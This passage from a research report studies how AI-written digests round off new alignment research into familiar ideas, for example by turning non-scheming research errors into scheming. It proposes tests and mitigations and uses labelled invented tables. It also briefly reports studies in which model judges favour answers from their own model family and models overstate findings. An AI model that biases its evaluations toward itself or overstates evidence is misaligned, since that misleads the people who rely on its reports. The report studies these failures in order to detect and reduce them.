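> 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1%. If all three rely on the same summary, and it has a 20% chance of omitting the claim, then the chance that they all miss it is 20%, which is 25 times as high. Real reviewers would fall somewhere between, because they use different models and many also read the paper. But an editor who sees three reports calling the work incremental has no way to tell three judgements from one judgement repeated.

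People could act on the wrong idea for longest if it shapes legislation. A legislator who mistakes the AI Security Institute's argument for a warning about scheming might support a law requiring tests for scheming, and agents that passed could then be certified despite the hidden errors in their research. This is closest to Drexler's opioid case, because the policy gains credibility from a paper that doesn't support it. Bills pass through committees and consultations, where an expert who knows the paper may object, so there are more chances to correct the mistake than in a grant decision, as long as the experts haven't read the same digest.

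Summaries could also lead gatekeepers to reject research for the wrong reason. If someone who thinks stories of AI takeover are science fiction reads a summary that makes gradual disempowerment sound like a slow takeover, they will dismiss it with an argument against takeover. Even if that argument is good, it has no bearing on whether competition between companies could leave people without influence.

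### Compared with reading nothing

People who read a digest often would not have read the paper without it. With 40,000 new papers a month, a researcher who refuses every digest still misses almost everything, so it makes sense to compare an imperfect account of many papers with no account of most of them.

An invented example shows how both sides can be right. A researcher has 100 new papers and time to read ten. Five of the 100 would change her work. Three of these advance ideas she knows, and two contain new ideas that resemble familiar ones. The table gives how many of the five she would find on average.

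| How she chooses | Advances on known ideas (of 3) | New ideas (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten papers at random | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The ten best-sounding digests, if digests round off the new ideas | 3 | 0 |
| The ten best-sounding digests, if digests keep distinguishing claims | 3 | 2 |

Even with the rounded digests, she finds six times as many important papers as she would by chance, so she would be right to use them and to report that they help. But the only papers she misses are the ones with new ideas, and she finds fewer of those than she would by chance. If every researcher in a field chose papers this way, the field could become more efficient but less likely to notice unfamiliar ideas, and no researcher could tell this from their own experience.

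The example overstates the value of digests in one respect, because real researchers don't choose what to read at random. They use titles, abstracts and colleagues' recommendations. An abstract is free, takes a minute to read, and may state the distinguishing claim in the authors' own words, as Bowkis and colleagues' does. A researcher's alternative to an AI digest is usually the abstract, so the digest has to be better than the abstract to be worth its risks. Sometimes it will be, for example when a reader has read the abstract and can't follow it, as happened to the reader who turned to GPT-5.

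Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports on experiments published in *PNAS Nexus* in which people who learned about a topic from model-written summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search. The summary readers also felt less invested in the advice they then wrote, which was sparser and less original. But searching takes more effort, and a busy person might skip it.

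Without an AI summary, an official with an hour to prepare for a meeting on AI risk might read only a news story, or nothing. Even if the summary describes gradual disempowerment as a slow takeover, the official still learns that serious researchers worry about losing control of AI, which is true and worth knowing. But the summary would be a poor basis for choosing between two bills. Reading nothing has one small advantage, because officials who know they haven't read about a paper may ask someone before they vote, and reading the summary gives them less reason to ask.

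## How can drift toward familiar ideas be detected?

Detecting drift toward familiar ideas requires comparing a summary with its paper. Most automatic checks only test whether the paper supports each statement in the summary, so a summary that omits every distinguishing claim will pass if everything left in it is accurate.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a current method of this kind, called HallDetect. A language model splits the summary into single claims. A smaller model, trained to recognise when one text implies or contradicts another, compares each claim with pieces of the source, from the whole document down to sixteenths of it. A claim's score is the highest probability that any piece supports it minus the highest probability that any piece contradicts it. If a claim scores zero or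 less, HallDetect flags the whole summary. Otherwise it combines the scores s₁ to sₙ of the n claims:

> hallucination score = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

Leaving out a new idea can improve a summary's hallucination score. Suppose a summary makes three claims, which score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The third scores lowest because it reports an unusual idea that is hard for the smaller model to match with the source. Removing that claim would lower the hallucination score from 0.26 to 0.10, so the summary would look more faithful.

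*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) applies a similar check to the AI answers above Google's search results. Of 98,020 claims in those answers, 89% were consistent with the cited pages. The study's "omitted" category covers claims in an answer that are missing from the pages it cites. The study doesn't count claims in those pages that the answer leaves out.

### Checks that start from the source

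Other methods start with a list of facts from the source and look for them in the summary. *UniSumEval* (2024) defines a summary's completeness as the share of key facts that a reader could infer from it. Language models propose the key facts, and people confirm that each is correct, relevant and significant. In *FineSurE* (2024), a language model also matches the key facts to the summary.

A completeness score gives every key fact equal weight. The invented paper near the start of this report, on conflicting goals, has about five key facts: the researchers trained five small models, two of them acquired unspecified goals, earlier work had warned of this, the goals conflicted, and the models' answers depended on which goal prevailed. The rounded summary keeps the first three and scores 60%. A summary that left out the total number of models and the earlier work, but kept the conflict and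 its effect on the answers, would also score 60%.

A detector could learn which facts matter most. Lin, Welch and colleagues (*OmitEHR*, 2026) trained one on clinicians' summaries to predict which sentences of a medical record a clinician would include. The same approach might work badly for new research, because a detector that learns what summaries usually mention could rank an unusual claim low.

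Asking a language model whether anything is missing doesn't work well either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took clinical notes they had checked against consultation transcripts and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They then tested how often model judges scored the flawed copy below the original, which would happen half the time by guessing. Across eight judge setups, the judges succeeded 79 to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered and 50 to 63% of the time when one was removed.

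The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with a missing fact and 3% of the complete notes. Another flagged 37% of the notes with a missing fact and 6% of the complete ones. Both versions still missed most omissions, although Fox and colleagues ran most of their judges without extended reasoning, to keep costs realistic. A test for rounding can make the task easier by giving the judge a short list of the claims that matter.

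### A test built for rounding

The following test could detect drift, though no published study appears to have run it. Testers would pair each new paper with a paper that sets out the well-known idea readers are most likely to mistake it for. Before seeing any summary, they would list the claims that distinguish the new paper from that idea. Graders would then mark whether the summary keeps each claim, omits it or replaces it with a claim from the well-known idea.

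For example, Bowkis and colleagues claim that AI agents doing alignment research could mislead their developers even if no agent is scheming. The familiar neighbour is the warning that scheming agents could sabotage the research. These invented sentences would get different grades:

| Grade | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|
| Kept | The agents' research could be dangerously wrong even if none of them is scheming. |
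| Omitted | The agents' research could be dangerously wrong. |
| Replaced | The agents' research could be dangerously wrong because some of them may be scheming. |

A high number of replaced claims wouldn't be enough to show drift, because an error-prone model might confuse the two ideas in either direction. The testers would therefore also have the model summarise the familiar papers, and count how often it replaced a claim true only of the familiar idea with the corresponding claim from the new paper.

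Suppose there are 40 new papers with five distinguishing claims each, and as many claims in the reverse direction. All the numbers here are invented:

| Grade | Claims in new papers (of 200) | Claims in familiar papers (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 110 | 150 |
| Omitted | 60 | 44 |
| Replaced | 30 (15%) | 6 (3%) |

The drift is 15% minus 3%, or 12 percentage points. If all the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.5 to 17.5 points. But one misreading of a paper may cause errors on several of its claims. In the extreme case, where all five claims in a paper always get the same grade, there are effectively only 40 observations in each direction, and the interval widens to about 0 to 24 points. Adding papers would therefore narrow the interval more than adding claims per paper.

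The reverse run can also mislead, because the familiar papers are famous and a model may summarise them from memory with fewer mistakes of every kind. It may also never have seen the new idea, which would make it unlikely to substitute that idea for the familiar one. Graders should therefore also count the claims in new papers that the model replaced with some other wrong claim. If it replaced 30 with the neighbour's claim and only five with other wrong claims, its errors lean toward the familiar idea. If it also replaced 30 with other wrong claims, it may just be bad at summarising new papers.

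Omissions need a comparison as well, since a summary can make a new idea sound familiar without stating anything false. In the example, the summaries omit 30% of the distinguishing claims. Testers could compare this with the omission rate for claims that are equally prominent in the new papers but also true of their neighbours. If the summaries omit 30% of those too, they are just short. If they omit only 15%, they drop what is new more often than what is familiar.

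When a paper differs from similar papers in ways that are hard to split into separate claims, testers could adapt a scale from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, which grades how much of a research question an earlier paper covers. On this scale, 0 means the earlier paper is unrelated, 2 means several core parts differ, 3 means one core part differs, and 4 means it answers the question. One grader would judge from the summary how closely the new paper matches the familiar idea, and another would judge from the paper itself. A higher grade from the summary would suggest that it makes the paper sound more familiar than it is.

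### Can readers tell which paper a summary describes?

In a blind identification test, readers would see a summary and short descriptions of the new paper and of a familiar idea it resembles, and choose which one the summary is about. If they are right 50% of the time, as they would be by guessing, the summary hasn't conveyed the difference to them.

Similar designs exist for other purposes. *GLIMPSE* (2024) treats summarising peer reviews as a game in which a listener has to work out which review a summary describes. In *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026), people compared human reviews of a paper with two machine-written reviews, without being told which of the two was about a different paper. The test proposed here would be harder, because the wrong answer is deliberately similar to the right one.

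Readers shouldn't be able to identify the paper from a superficial clue. If only one paper used five models, a summary that mentions "five small models" could reveal the paper even if it lost the whole idea. The testers should therefore remove newly coined names from the summaries and write descriptions that differ only in their ideas.

Unsure readers may also tend to pick the idea they know. To allow for this, half the summaries should be of the familiar papers. A reader who always picks the familiar paper will then be right about all of the familiar papers and none of the new ones, an average of 50%. The average therefore shows whether the summaries preserve the difference, and the gap between accuracy on familiar and new papers shows which way readers lean.

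Results for individual summaries also matter. If half the summaries of new papers are perfectly clear and the other half mislead every reader, accuracy on those papers is 50%, the same as if readers had guessed. Ten readers per summary are enough to roughly identify the clear ones, because eight or more of the ten would be right by luck only about 5% of the time.

The same readers should also try to identify other papers from their original abstracts, because a paper may sound familiar before anyone summarises it. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that the titles and abstracts of papers written with AI help were closer to the centre of their topics than those of other papers, though its discussion points out that such papers can still be novel. But if readers can't tell a paper from a similar one by its abstract, the abstract is part of the problem too.

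A language model could do a rough version of this test without readers. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in a source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes to a model that reads the altered source. The probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions the fact and hardly change if it doesn't. To check for rounding, testers could replace the paper's distinguishing claim with the corresponding claim from its neighbour.

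In a test on 80 pairs of summaries, this method picked out the summary with the omission in 76–83% of comparisons, depending on the model. After Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for harmless rewording, the figure fell to 59–62%. The method's results therefore depend partly on wording, which is a serious fault in a test for rounding because a good summary may explain a new idea in different words.

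### What could distort the results

If a model saw the new paper or other people's accounts of it during training, its summary could be accurate from memory, or could repeat someone else's mistake of making the paper sound like a familiar idea. Papers published after the model was trained, like those in Zyskind's main test, avoid both problems. But alignment researchers often post ideas on forums long before they publish a paper, so testers would also have to check for earlier posts. The familiar idea that a summary might drift toward should be one the model knows, since the test is meant to detect that idea's influence.

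The testers' choice of neighbour could also decide the result. If they choose it after reading the summaries, they can always find an old idea that fits. They should fix the pairs beforehand, and preferably let someone else choose them. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that extracts a paper's claimed contributions and searches for related earlier work, which could supply candidates. The closest earlier paper may be obscure, though, so people who know the field would still have to judge which candidate readers are likely to think of. Testers could instead build the pairs, as Zyskind did by changing one or two parts of a published question. They would then know exactly what differs, but they would have to write an artificial paper for the model to summarise.

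Model judges may also favour the familiar claim. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark answers against an answer key, then replaced the key's correct answers with wrong ones. The judges were supposed to follow the key, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 48.7 percentage points because it often relied on its prior knowledge instead. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points, so newer judges may be much better at following the key. A judge that behaves like GPT-4o could accept the familiar claim because it matches the judge's prior knowledge, even when the judge has been given the paper's own claim.

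Judges also favour text from related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared four families of open models and found that each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the others. These answers were also more predictable to that judge, which statistically accounted for much of the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own answers when they used a detailed marking scheme.

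In Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, post-training made small model judges more sensitive to a story's length and position but barely increased their preference for predictable stories. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their judges changed their choice in 55% of cases. Tests with model judges should therefore show each pair in both orders and use judges from several model families. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also excluded each model's verdict on its own summaries.

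People should grade at least a sample of the summaries. A paper's authors know best what distinguishes it. In *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation*, an author of each of five papers graded ChatGPT's summaries without knowing that an AI had written them. But authors are hard to recruit. For *ScienceMeter* (2025), researchers emailed the first author of each of 500 papers and asked them to check one true and one false claim about their work. Only 43 replied, but their corrections were useful. They accepted 38 of the true claims and 29 of the false ones as suitable, and rewrote the rest.

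Because authors also have an interest in their work seeming new, they could list the distinguishing claims and leave the grading to people with no stake in the paper. Those graders may miss things too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, though they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

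Two people should grade each claim independently, and the testers should report how far they agree beyond chance. In the example, 55% of the claims in new papers are kept, 30% omitted and 15% replaced. Two graders who assigned grades at random in those proportions would agree on 41.5% of claims. If they actually agree on 85%, Cohen's kappa is

> (0.85 − 0.415) / (1 − 0.415) ≈ 0.74

Clear written definitions can raise agreement between graders. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of various clinical details, kappa was 0.18 without written criteria. It was 0.66 with written criteria, but that comparison used different models and mostly different details. High agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right, especially when the models may share a bias.

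### Could "Drift Inspector" supply the claims?

Listing distinguishing claims by hand would take a lot of time, but part of the task can be automated. *Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split abstracts into "atomic contribution claims". Each claim is a single checkable statement of what a paper adds, makes sense on its own, and leaves out background and earlier work. The tool then groups similar claims from different years and tracks which groups grow or shrink. The "drift" in its name refers to this change in a research field, and the tool doesn't examine summaries.

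Three of the authors checked 136 of these claims, mixed with 44 invalid ones planted without their knowledge. They individually rated 97.8%, 91.8% and 90.5% of the 136 as good, meaning a single, self-contained contribution that was faithful to the abstract. At least two of the three rejected each planted claim. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84 when "unsure" ratings were left out and 0.76 when "unsure" was counted as "bad".

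Karimov and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The tool reads only abstracts, the human check covered a single conference on language processing, and annotators from the same team may agree partly because they share the same training. A more serious gap for detecting rounding is that the annotators judged the claims the model had extracted but did not check whether it had missed any. The extraction could therefore have the same fault as the summaries, especially since the model is instructed to leave out a claim if it is unsure.

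Testers could still adapt the method by running it on full papers, having people add any missing claims, and keeping only the claims that are false of the familiar idea that the paper resembles. The instructions mainly cover new methods, datasets and findings, so for alignment papers testers would also have to request arguments and conditions, such as "even when agents are not scheming". Extracting claims is cheap, at about 50 cents per 1,000 abstracts with the cheaper of the two models Karimov and colleagues used.

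The tool leaves about 36% of the claims ungrouped, because forcing each one into the nearest group would mix it with claims that it only resembles. A test for rounding should likewise let graders say that a claim has no familiar counterpart.

### Checking one summary

A reader who has one summary and access to the paper can do a shorter version of the test:

1. Name the familiar idea that the summary brings to mind.
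2. Look in the paper's abstract, and then its introduction, for a sentence that separates the paper from that idea. Phrases such as "unlike", "even when" and "rather than" often introduce one.
3. Look for the same point in the summary.
4. If it isn't there, ask whether the summary would fit a paper about the familiar idea equally well.

The invented summary of Bowkis and colleagues' paper reminds the reader of scheming. The second sentence of the abstract distinguishes the paper's subject from scheming, but the summary omits this distinction and would fit a paper about scheming agents, so it fails the check. The check works only if the reader thinks of the right familiar idea, which a newcomer to the field may not know. They could show the summary to a colleague who hasn't read the paper and ask what they think the paper is about.

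## What reduces the drift?

Nobody appears to have tested a way to stop AI summaries from making new alignment research sound like familiar ideas. Researchers have tried to stop models from stating findings too broadly, losing facts in repeated translation, and obscuring which questions are open. Some of the methods that worked might also help with this problem.

### Asking for accuracy

When Peters and Chin-Yee told models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled (an odds ratio of 1.90, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26). Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference on average. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions:

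| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Only Claude did better when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may backfire, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they didn't test this. Grawitch's informal trial suggests that the accuracy prompt may do less harm in newer models, but there is no good evidence that it helps.

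A more specific instruction may work better. Mohamed and colleagues tried three prompts in their chains of repeated translation. The loosest was just a request for a translation, while the strictest included an instruction not to "add, omit, or modify any details". Stricter prompts preserved more facts. However, they tested only one small model on 30 news articles, and a summary, unlike a translation, has to leave details out. A request for accuracy doesn't specify which details matter most.

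Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, which they haven't tested either. The instruction would almost certainly improve a model's score on their measure, but it wouldn't restore omitted details such as the body mass index result in the dulaglutide trial.

The advice to use Claude or older models quickly became outdated. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol overstated their evidence less often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on all four sets of questions that Singha Roy and colleagues used.

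### Lowering the temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. For example, if half the summaries at 0.7 had a broad conclusion, about 19% would have one at 0.

Mohamed and colleagues saw a similar effect when Llama translated news articles into French and back 100 times. At a temperature close to 0, the articles lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, they kept losing facts. After 100 rounds at the lowest temperature, one article still reported that European football's governing body had fined the English and Irish associations after the crowd booed their anthems. At temperature 1, it reported only that the associations had been "sanctioned"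 over "incidents" before the match.

Low temperatures don't seem to make summaries harder to follow. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, people compared human summaries with models' summaries at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. They never preferred the human summaries for coherence more than half the time.

However, developers can't lower the temperature on some of the strongest current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless reasoning is off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says Fable 5.1 keeps an earlier model's restriction on such settings. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to different companies' models, Fable returns an error if a developer changes the temperature from its default. Developers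 can still lower the temperature on many open models and on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off.

A low temperature could also make a model more likely to replace a paper's new idea with a familiar one. If the model's most probable summary describes the familiar idea, temperature 0 would almost always produce that description, while a higher temperature would sometimes produce a summary that keeps the new idea. This is an inference from how temperature works, and the studies of temperature didn't measure it.

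### Giving the model more of the paper

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. This contradicts Grawitch's view that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, but the study covers only one model and a few journals from one publisher. The paper suggests giving models the full text and favours open licences that let AI systems process papers. But models given the full text still overstated conclusions in studies by Peters and Chin-Yee and by Singha Roy and colleagues.

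Developers could also repeat important sentences in the prompt. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, had six open models summarise eight abstracts about yeast. Repeating one or two key sentences after the abstract made the summaries' wording closer to the abstract's, but so did repeating random sentences. Similar wording doesn't show that a summary kept what is new. A further study could test this by repeating the sentence that says what is new in a paper and checking whether more summaries keep it.

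### Zyskind's corrected answers

The largest improvement came from changing how models report what they already know. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind asked each model for a yes-or-no judgment and for separate checks of the papers it had cited, then put the results into a fixed template. The rebuilt answer states the judgment, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and lists the other papers as related work. For the question about predicting what personal information people will share, it might read like this (the wording is invented):

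No one appears to have studied this question. The closest paper simulates people's privacy decisions, but in other settings and with a much longer history for each person.

On the 40 conference questions, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%. When all six models worked from the same lists of papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%.

Some of this gain is automatic, because the reporting gap compares answers with the model's judgment, and the template states that judgment. But stating the judgment isn't enough to make the whole answer clear. When Zyskind only asked the models to begin with their judgment, the opening matched the judgment they gave separately 91% of the time, but just 63% of the answers were clear. The rest of the answer often still made the question sound partly answered.

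In a smaller test with 30 open and 30 studied questions, rewording the request worked almost as well as the template. Zyskind asked which published studies had addressed a question and what they had found, instead of asking whether anyone had studied it. Astra's share of clear answers to the open questions rose from 3% to 80%, compared with 83% for the template. Sonnet's rose from 47% to 90%, compared with 93%. For the studied questions, the reworded request never caused either model to miss the paper that contained the answer, so the clearer answers didn't come from ignoring earlier work.

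The template preserves any mistake in the model's judgment. With the shared lists, Claude Fable 5.1 judged only 82% of the open questions to be unstudied, and its rebuilt answers plainly called the same 82% open. Most of its ordinary answers were vague, but none said outright that someone had already studied the question, so the template can turn a vague answer into a clearly wrong one.

The effect on the AI models that stood in for researchers was mixed. The table shows how often they advised explaining what a project adds to earlier work:

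| Readers | Original answer | Advice before correction (%) | Advice after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and Luna | Not plainly open | 84 | 58 |
| Sonnet and Luna | Plainly open | 23 | 40 |
| Opus and Astra | Not plainly open | 96 | 50 |
| Opus and Astra | Plainly open | 46 | 29 |

For Sonnet and Luna, the two changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate fell only from 52% to 49%. One possible reason for the rise from 23% to 40% is that the template always describes the closest paper, which may prompt a comparison that the original answer didn't make. Opus and Astra gave the advice less often in both groups.

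### A version for summaries

The same approach might work for summaries, though no published study appears to have tried it. Before writing a digest, a program would ask the model two questions in separate sessions: which well-known idea readers are most likely to confuse with the paper's idea, and where the paper departs from it. The second answer would have to quote a sentence from the paper. A template would then put the difference at the top of the digest. For the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, the result might be:

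> **Main claim:** AI agents' alignment research could mislead developers even if no agent is scheming.
> **Easily confused with:** warnings that scheming agents could sabotage alignment research.
> **Difference:** the errors here come from flawed human judgement, so tests for scheming would not find them.

There is some reason to expect this to work, since Zyskind's models rejected most of their own exaggerated claims when they checked the cited papers separately.

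This approach could also fail if the model names the wrong familiar idea, because the digest would then distinguish the paper from something nobody would have confused it with. Asking where a paper differs from an older idea assumes that it does, so the model might exaggerate a trivial difference or invent one. The program should accept "nowhere" as an answer, and the quotation would let readers check any difference the model reports.

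A fair test would count how many distinguishing claims these digests keep and compare them with ordinary digests of the same length. If the lengths differed, the new digests might do better only because they are longer. The test should also include some papers that present an old idea under a new name, to see whether the template makes them sound original.

### What readers can do

When an idea feels familiar, Kulveit advises readers to ask what might be getting lost, then "tag" the differences by putting them into words. He also suggests drawing the two ideas or remembering cases where they predict different things. For example, a model with one wrong goal might pursue it regardless of how someone words a question, but in a model with several conflicting subagents, the wording could decide which one prevails.

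One of Kulveit's readers doubted that tagging would work, because people don't notice when they have rounded an idea off to a familiar one. The reader suggested instead checking, whenever an idea seems already known, that it really is the known idea. Kulveit's advice is similar in that it also starts from the feeling of recognition. The objection applies mainly to people who look for differences only when an idea strikes them as new.

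Experts recognise most of what they read, usually correctly, so checking every time whether an idea is really familiar would take too long. It makes more sense to check when a decision depends on it, such as before rejecting a grant proposal as a duplicate. Someone using an AI digest also needs to read the abstract, because the digest may have left out what makes the work different.

Another of Kulveit's readers proposed a shared catalogue that defines concepts and compares similar ones, but doubted that the field would agree on a single catalogue. A digest program could look up the familiar idea in such a catalogue instead of relying on the model to think of it. None of this advice has been tested on people or models.

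### What authors can do

Authors can state what their paper does not claim, as Hubinger and colleagues did when they warned that a mesa-optimizer is not a subagent. This helps people who read the paper, but a summary may omit the disclaimer because it isn't a finding. Naming the familiar idea could even make a model more likely to substitute it for the new one, since Zyskind's models hedged more when they were given the closest paper.

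It is probably safer to build the difference into the main claim. Compare two invented versions of an abstract:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Separate disclaimer | The agents' research could be dangerously wrong. We do not claim that the agents are scheming. |
| Built into the claim | The agents' research could be dangerously wrong even if none of them is scheming. |

A summary can drop the disclaimer and still quote the first sentence exactly. The disclaimer is also weaker because it leaves open whether the danger would remain without scheming, which is the paper's main point.

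Before publishing, authors can ask several models to summarise the draft, each in a fresh session, and check whether the summaries include the claim that distinguishes the paper from earlier work. If most omit it, the abstract may need rewriting. A good result doesn't guarantee that other models will keep the claim, but the check takes a few minutes and authors already know what to look for.
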